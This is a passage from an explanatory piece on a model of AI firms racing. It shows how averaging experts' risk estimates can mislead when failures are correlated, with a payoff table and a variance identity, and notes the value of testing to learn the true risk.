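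These scores could help officials decide where to look first, but they are not probabilities. A model with a score of 40 is not twice as likely to cause a disaster as one with a score of 20, and 10,000 hours of testing may have missed a critical fault. Mehta accepts that the measurements needed to detect links between developers do not exist yet, and that developers would try to manipulate the scores. The scheme could eventually supply data on near misses, which would be a better basis for estimating p_r than stories alone.

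### Why the average belief can mislead

Without measurements of the risk, a government might average several experts' estimates and use the result in the model. This is harmless when each firm's loss is confined, because the average payoff then falls linearly as the risk rises, but it can give the wrong answer when failures combine.

This example uses the running case, with two unsafe firms and a speed advantage of 4. Half the experts think the risk is 10 percent and half think it is 90 percent, so the average is 50 percent. In the table, "disagreement" means that we calculate the result at each risk separately and then average the results. Two safe firms produce 100 in every row.

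| How losses arise | Using the average risk of 50% | Allowing for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm can lose only its own gains | 200 | 200 |
| One disaster ruins both firms | 100 | 164 |
| Firms' losses are confined, but the public loses 300 if both fail | 125 | 77 |

In the second row, the chance that neither firm has a disaster is 25 percent if the risk is known to be 50 percent. It is 81 percent at a risk of 10 percent and 1 percent at a risk of 90 percent, which averages 41 percent. The disagreement breaks the tie between safety and speed in favour of speed.

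The third row shows the opposite effect. The chance that both firms fail is 25 percent if we use the average risk, but 41 percent if we calculate it under each of the two beliefs and then average the results. Speed looks better than safety under the average belief, but worse once we account for the disagreement.

For two firms, the gap in both rows comes from the same quantity, the variance of the beliefs, which measures how far apart they are:

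**average of (1 − p)² = (1 − average p)² + variance of p**

Here the variance is 0.16. Uncertainty about the risk acts like a shared cause, because if the pessimists are right, both firms are in great danger at once. Like any shared cause, it can favour either speed or safety, depending on whether one failure is enough to cause the harm. An official who knew only that experts disagreed therefore could not tell which of the two to favour.

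Finding out which experts are right would be worth more than averaging their estimates well. In the second row, counting only the firms, speed produces 324 if the risk is 10 percent and 4 if it is 90 percent. If a test revealed the true risk before the race, firms could race in the first case and be careful in the second, for an average of 212 instead of 164. Under the reconstructed payoffs, firms that copy one another would tend to make those choices without a rule, provided they believed the test, since they favour safety once the risk exceeds 88 percent.
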